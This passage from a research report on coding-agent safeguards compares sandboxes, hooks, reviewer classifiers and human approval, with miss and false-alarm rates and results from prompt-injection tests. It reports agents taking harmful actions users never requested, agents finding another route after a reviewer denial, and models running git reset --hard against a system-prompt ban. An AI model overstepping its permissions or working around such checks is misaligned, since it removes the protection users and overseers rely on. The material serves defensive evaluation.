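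OpenAI advises users to start on a feature branch with a clean `git status` and to commit often. These habits take seconds and need no new software. Pushing to a private repository before each long session adds a copy outside the machine.

### What the limits cost

The most common drawback of a sandbox is that ordinary work fails. Codex blocks package downloads until the user approves network access. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker doesn't work, and most database programs can't connect even to an approved address. On macOS, `git push` over SSH fails, though pushing over HTTPS works.

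A user who keeps running into these failures may switch the sandbox off, but a narrower exception is usually enough. In Claude Code, `allowWrite` lets commands write to one more folder and `allowedDomains` lets them connect to one more domain, while the rest of the sandbox stays in place. `excludedCommands` is a much broader exception because matching commands run with the user's full access.

A separate environment takes more work to set up. OpenAI says it chose to restrict commands on the user's own machine because many developers' laptops are hard to reproduce in a container and some tools have to run on the laptop itself.

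OpenAI's own setup shows a similar compromise. According to OpenAI (2026), its administrators don't allow full-access mode, and Codex has to ask before it contacts an unfamiliar domain. But the sample configuration makes all of `~/development` writable. This saves prompts when a task involves several projects, but it also lets a faulty script in one project delete files in the others. OpenAI documents that `.git` is protected only at the top level of each writable folder, so the other projects' histories may be exposed too.

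A programmer who wants long runs without approval prompts can give the agent a container with its own clone and a token for one repository. The worst local accident then destroys only that clone. This setup still isn't safe for a stranger's project. OpenAI warns that a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login.

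## How well do hooks, automatic reviewers and human approvals work?

A check can fail by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false alarm). A check that blocks everything never misses, so a miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Hooks, reviewer models and people make both kinds of mistake, but researchers have rarely measured all three on the same actions.

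### A hook that looks up a version number

One of the clearest tests of a hook concerns outdated packages rather than Git. When an agent adds a package to a project, the model may write a version number from its training data even though a newer release has fixed known security flaws. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a hook that runs before the agent changes a manifest, the file that lists a project's packages.

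YUL looks up each package in the relevant public registry. If the agent tries to write `numpy==1.26.4` and the latest release is 2.5.4, YUL blocks the write and sends the model the version to use. It also blocks version ranges that exclude the latest release, and packages that don't exist, which the model has probably made up. In Claude Code, it blocks a call by returning exit code 2.

The researchers wrote 60 programming tasks, ten for each of six package systems. No task mentioned a package, so the agent had to choose one and decide how to declare it. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did every task three times with YUL and three times without. They excluded runs in which the agent never declared the expected package. In the remaining runs, the researchers counted a declaration as stale if it ruled out the latest release.

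| Package system | Stale runs without YUL, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs without YUL, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The overall percentages depend heavily on GitHub Actions, which has no command that fetches the latest version, so both models wrote a version number from memory every time. Without the GitHub Actions runs, the percentages fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. For npm and PyPI, the agents mostly used commands that look up the latest release, and YUL had nothing to correct.

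With YUL installed, Opus declared a stale version in 42 of 144 runs and DeepSeek in 54 of 148. These runs are separate from those in the table, and the counts match by coincidence. After YUL's correction, 39 of the 42 Opus runs and 52 of the 54 DeepSeek runs ended on the latest release.

Five runs did not. In two, Opus declared a package in a part of Cargo's manifest that YUL doesn't read. In a third, Opus deliberately kept an older release for compatibility. In the other two, DeepSeek rejected the correction. The suggested releases were newer than its training data, and it flagged the message as possibly planted to mislead it. DeepSeek did this in 11 runs but usually still accepted the new version.

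Opus never voiced it. Sharma and colleagues think this is because Claude Code labels the message as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat hook feedback as coming from the user. OpenCode returned the same text as an ordinary tool error. The two setups used different models, so the label may not fully explain the difference, but a hook's message can easily include the hook's name and purpose.

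YUL let through two of 96 stale versions. That miss rate of about 2% is very low, but Sharma and colleagues overstate the result when they write that YUL guarantees no stale version gets through.

### Is the newest release the safest?

YUL treats the latest release as the right one, but a new release can contain new bugs or be incompatible with the rest of the project. Both agents sometimes chose an old version deliberately, for example because a Kotlin project had to run on Java 7.

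A new release can also be malicious, for instance if an attacker publishes it with a stolen npm token. YUL would then reject the older, safe version and direct the agent to the harmful one. Some teams therefore wait several days before adopting any update. Sharma and colleagues mention only that such waiting periods leave projects exposed to old flaws for longer.

The study counted version numbers, not vulnerabilities, and did not test whether the finished programs worked. It therefore shows that the hook enforces its rule, but not that the rule makes projects safer. A team could keep the hook and change the rule, for example to require the newest release that is at least a week old and has no known vulnerability. A script can check both conditions.

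### Facts and intentions

YUL performs well partly because a script can look up the latest release in the registry, and the result doesn't depend on what the user said or how the model understood it. Checking whether a deletion is intended is much harder. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested in UnderspecBench often misjudged what the user meant.

| Question before an action | Where a script can find the answer |
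|---|---|
| Is this the latest release? | The package registry |
| Would this push remove commits from `main`? | The Git history |
| Would `git reset --hard` destroy uncommitted edits? | The output of `git status` |
| Does the user still need the branch `login-test`? | Nowhere, unless the user has written it down |

A hook can sometimes avoid the last kind of question by checking a related fact. Suppose an agent tries to run `git clean -fd`. The hook can't determine whether the user needs the untracked files, but it can check whether a backup contains them and block the command until one does. The user can then restore the files if the agent misunderstood the request.

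Many rules that developers write for their agents need more than a simple pattern to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automated count suggested that the controls covered 16.6% of the rules, and human labels suggested a lower share. For example, enforcing "never commit secrets" requires checking the contents of the commit, which no permission pattern does. A hook can run a secret scanner on the staged files, subject to the scanner's limits.

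### Do people read what they approve?

When no script can find the answer, the obvious option is to ask the user. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. It attributes the high rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them.

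A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users approve prompts without reading them. If 99 of 100 prompts are for harmless commands, a user who reads every one carefully will approve 99%. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't accept everything. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and most of those reasons don't apply to a command like `npm test`.

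Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. The testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Asking these testers as well as the classifier would have stopped only 6 more commands.

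The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The experiment probably makes human review look worse than it is for programmers working on their own code, because the testers had no files to lose and were paid to finish a task. Anthropic also sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a difference as large as 89% to 13.6%.

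Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as serious as damaging a production system, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people in manual mode may have been doing riskier work. The figures don't cover sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

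Many users avoid approval prompts by writing allow rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line program had written at least one for shell commands. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python` or `node`, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. Auto mode suspends such broad rules until the user switches to another mode.

### Worried developers who approve anyway

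Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 62% were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Yet 64% often approved actions without close review in at least one of seven categories, which included running destructive commands, reading secrets and connecting to the internet.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review.

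Surprisingly, developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% (103 of 147) often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who reported none, so their odds were about three times as high.

Someone who uses agents all day sees more prompts, hears about more incidents and has more opportunities to approve things quickly, so the association doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. The odds were still 2.76 times as high after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but factors they couldn't adjust for, such as workload and type of project, might matter.

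The survey asked each person only once, so the order of events is also unknown. Some developers may have approved actions carelessly first and learned about incidents as a result. Others may rely on a different safeguard, such as watching the agent's output and interrupting it, which 57% of all respondents said they did.

The survey answers are also self-reported, and the final sample isn't representative of developers. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after discarding suspicious or careless responses. Approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible, and the researchers don't treat it as a mistake in itself. The survey still gives good reason to doubt that warnings alone will make people read prompts more carefully.

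### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier takes over most of this work. Anthropic's March post describes two stages, both then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The action runs if the first stage allows it; otherwise, the second stage considers the same information, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

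The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't mislead the classifier. It also removes tool results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. This made the classifier more accurate in Anthropic's tests.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic cases |
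|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also raises the share of real cases missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepts the extra misses because blocking 850 of every 10,000 actions would make the agent very frustrating to use.

The 17% figure is uncertain because it is only about nine actions out of 52. By a standard calculation, the true rate for actions like these could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions also come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

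In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since March, for example by giving it the repository's Git status before a destructive command. In August it reported that the classifier's miss rate on a set of synthetic attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%. It hasn't published a new figure for the 52 real cases, so the effect on ordinary mistakes is unclear.

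### OpenAI's figures for Codex

Codex has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, but it examines far fewer actions because the sandbox handles the rest. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
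| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which Codex found another way | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox would have interrupted the user. With Auto-review, only three did.

In a separate test, the reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that users had approved. The other 0.9% aren't all false alarms, because users sometimes approve things they shouldn't. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for example with an irreversible operation. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases these percentages cover, so readers can't tell how precise they are.

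OpenAI's miss rate of 9.7% can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's came from real sessions. The reviewers also do different jobs. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer evaluates only the agent's requests to cross a boundary, so it doesn't protect untracked files that a command is allowed to delete inside the project. OpenAI calls it "not a deterministic security guarantee" and recommends using it in addition to a good sandbox.

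Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 attacks, each tried ten times, that planted instructions in material the agent reads. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without the classifier, so the test shows very little about what auto mode adds.

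For Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This is a large improvement, but full access also removes the sandbox, so Auto-review may not account for all of the difference. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review soon after the test.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Some of the researchers behind UnderspecBench also tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of work, such as deleting old Git branches. The targets that the user had authorised closely resembled others that had to stay untouched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and a stronger Claude model judged whether each was authorised. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44.

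| Task | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old Git branches | 17 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Cancel computing jobs | 17 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Restart services | 3 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Delete stored build files | 78 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Most of the misses came from one task, deleting stored build files. Without that task, auto mode still allowed 37 of 58 unauthorised actions (64%). Some of the misses were actions that the classifier isn't designed to review. Of the actions it did review, it allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

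The benefit for the user was small. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with almost all permission checks turned off. The classifier helped with service restarts but did not change the share of branch clean-ups that ended safely.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%. The researchers deliberately wrote requests that were hard to interpret, and more than half of the actions in the test were unauthorised, whereas unauthorised actions are probably rare in ordinary work. The test also used the April version of auto mode, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information about Git. But people do ask agents to "clean up my old branches", and 17 misses in 22 is a poor result for that request.

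### Fifty false alarms for four catches

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than catches. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, 5 of them destructive, and a reviewer misses 20% of the destructive calls and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The reviewer would catch 4 destructive calls and raise about 50 false alarms. These numbers are invented, but both rates are close to those Anthropic reported.

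| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive calls | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Harmless calls | about 50 | about 9,945 | 9,995 |

The reviewer makes the right decision in more than 99% of cases, but only 4 of its roughly 54 alarms (about 7%) are for destructive commands. Someone who reads them all may start to assume that the next alarm is false too.

If that person were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, they would stop an average of about 0.5 of the four commands that the reviewer had caught. Real users might do better, especially if the prompt says why the reviewer objected. Still, sending every alarm to a person can let through most of the dangerous commands that the reviewer catches.

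Auto mode instead sends the denial back to the model, which usually tries a safer approach. A false alarm then leads to one extra attempt, and nobody has to review it. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if the run is non-interactive.

Reducing false alarms makes alarms more reliable by a much larger margin than catching more destructive calls does. If the reviewer in the example caught all five destructive calls instead of four, the share of its alarms that were real would rise only from 7% to 9%. If it still caught four but its false-alarm rate were 0.05%, it would raise about five false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms would be real.

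Checking fewer calls also reduces false alarms. If only 200 of the 10,000 calls are Git commands that could destroy or publish something, a hook that runs only on those would raise about one false alarm at the same 0.5% rate. But it would miss every other destructive call, so it works best alongside a sandbox.

### Running the command before judging it

A project's own files can make a command as ordinary as `make clean` delete source code, and a reviewer can't tell this from the command's text. If the reviewer could see the command's effects first, it might approve fewer harmful commands and block fewer safe ones.

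*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs a command before a reviewer model decides whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's container, turns off the network and runs the command. It then gives the reviewer a short report of the effects, such as which files changed and whether the command read a password file. If the reviewer allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

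The researchers also installed Caper as a hook in Claude Code, in place of auto mode's classifier, and left everything else the same. This is close to a controlled test of a hook:

| | Auto mode's classifier | Caper as a hook |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that ended in harm, first benchmark (682 tasks) | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| Tasks that ended in harm, second benchmark (102 tasks) | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Dangerous tasks completed safely, second benchmark | 7.8% | 40.2% |
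| Harmless versions of those tasks blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |

The second benchmark favours Caper because Caper's developers built it around commands whose text hides what they do. The first is fairer because other researchers created it, and the improvement there is much smaller. Both systems used a GPT model as the reviewer, so the figures for auto mode don't describe the version that Anthropic supplies. Each system did every task only once.

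The effects report's contribution is clearer in a further comparison outside Claude Code, where the same reviewer model judged commands in the second benchmark with and without the report. Without it, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With it, harm fell to 7.8% and blocked harmless versions to 1.0%. The model no longer had to predict what a command would do, but it still had to judge whether the user wanted those effects.

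Caper takes about three seconds to review a typical command, roughly as long as the same reviewer takes without the report. The trial run adds about half a second when the reviewer allows the command.

Caper can undo only what happens inside the container. It could show which files `git clean -fd` deletes and then restore them. But a trial run of `git push` without a network can't show whether the server would accept the push, so a server rule is better for that.

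### Hooks against destructive Git commands

No controlled test of hooks against destructive Git commands appears to have been published. Such a test would give the same agents the same tasks with and without a hook, then measure the damage and count the harmless commands the hook blocked. YUL's results are for package versions and Caper's are for shell commands in general, so neither shows how often the force-push script from the earlier section would prevent a loss.

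*OctoBench* (2026), which tests how well models follow instructions from different sources, provides some evidence about the alternative, a written ban. In two of its examples, the system prompt prohibited destructive Git commands, but the user asked for a hard reset. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and ChatGLM-4.6 both took precautions, such as checking the repository's status, and then ran `git reset --hard`.

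Researchers also use wrappers to protect their experiments. The test setup in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) blocked `git push` and `git commit` with wrappers on the `PATH` and with Claude Code's tool restrictions. The researchers also removed the remotes and GitHub tokens and cut off access to GitHub. They used these layers as a precaution and did not measure how much damage each one prevented.
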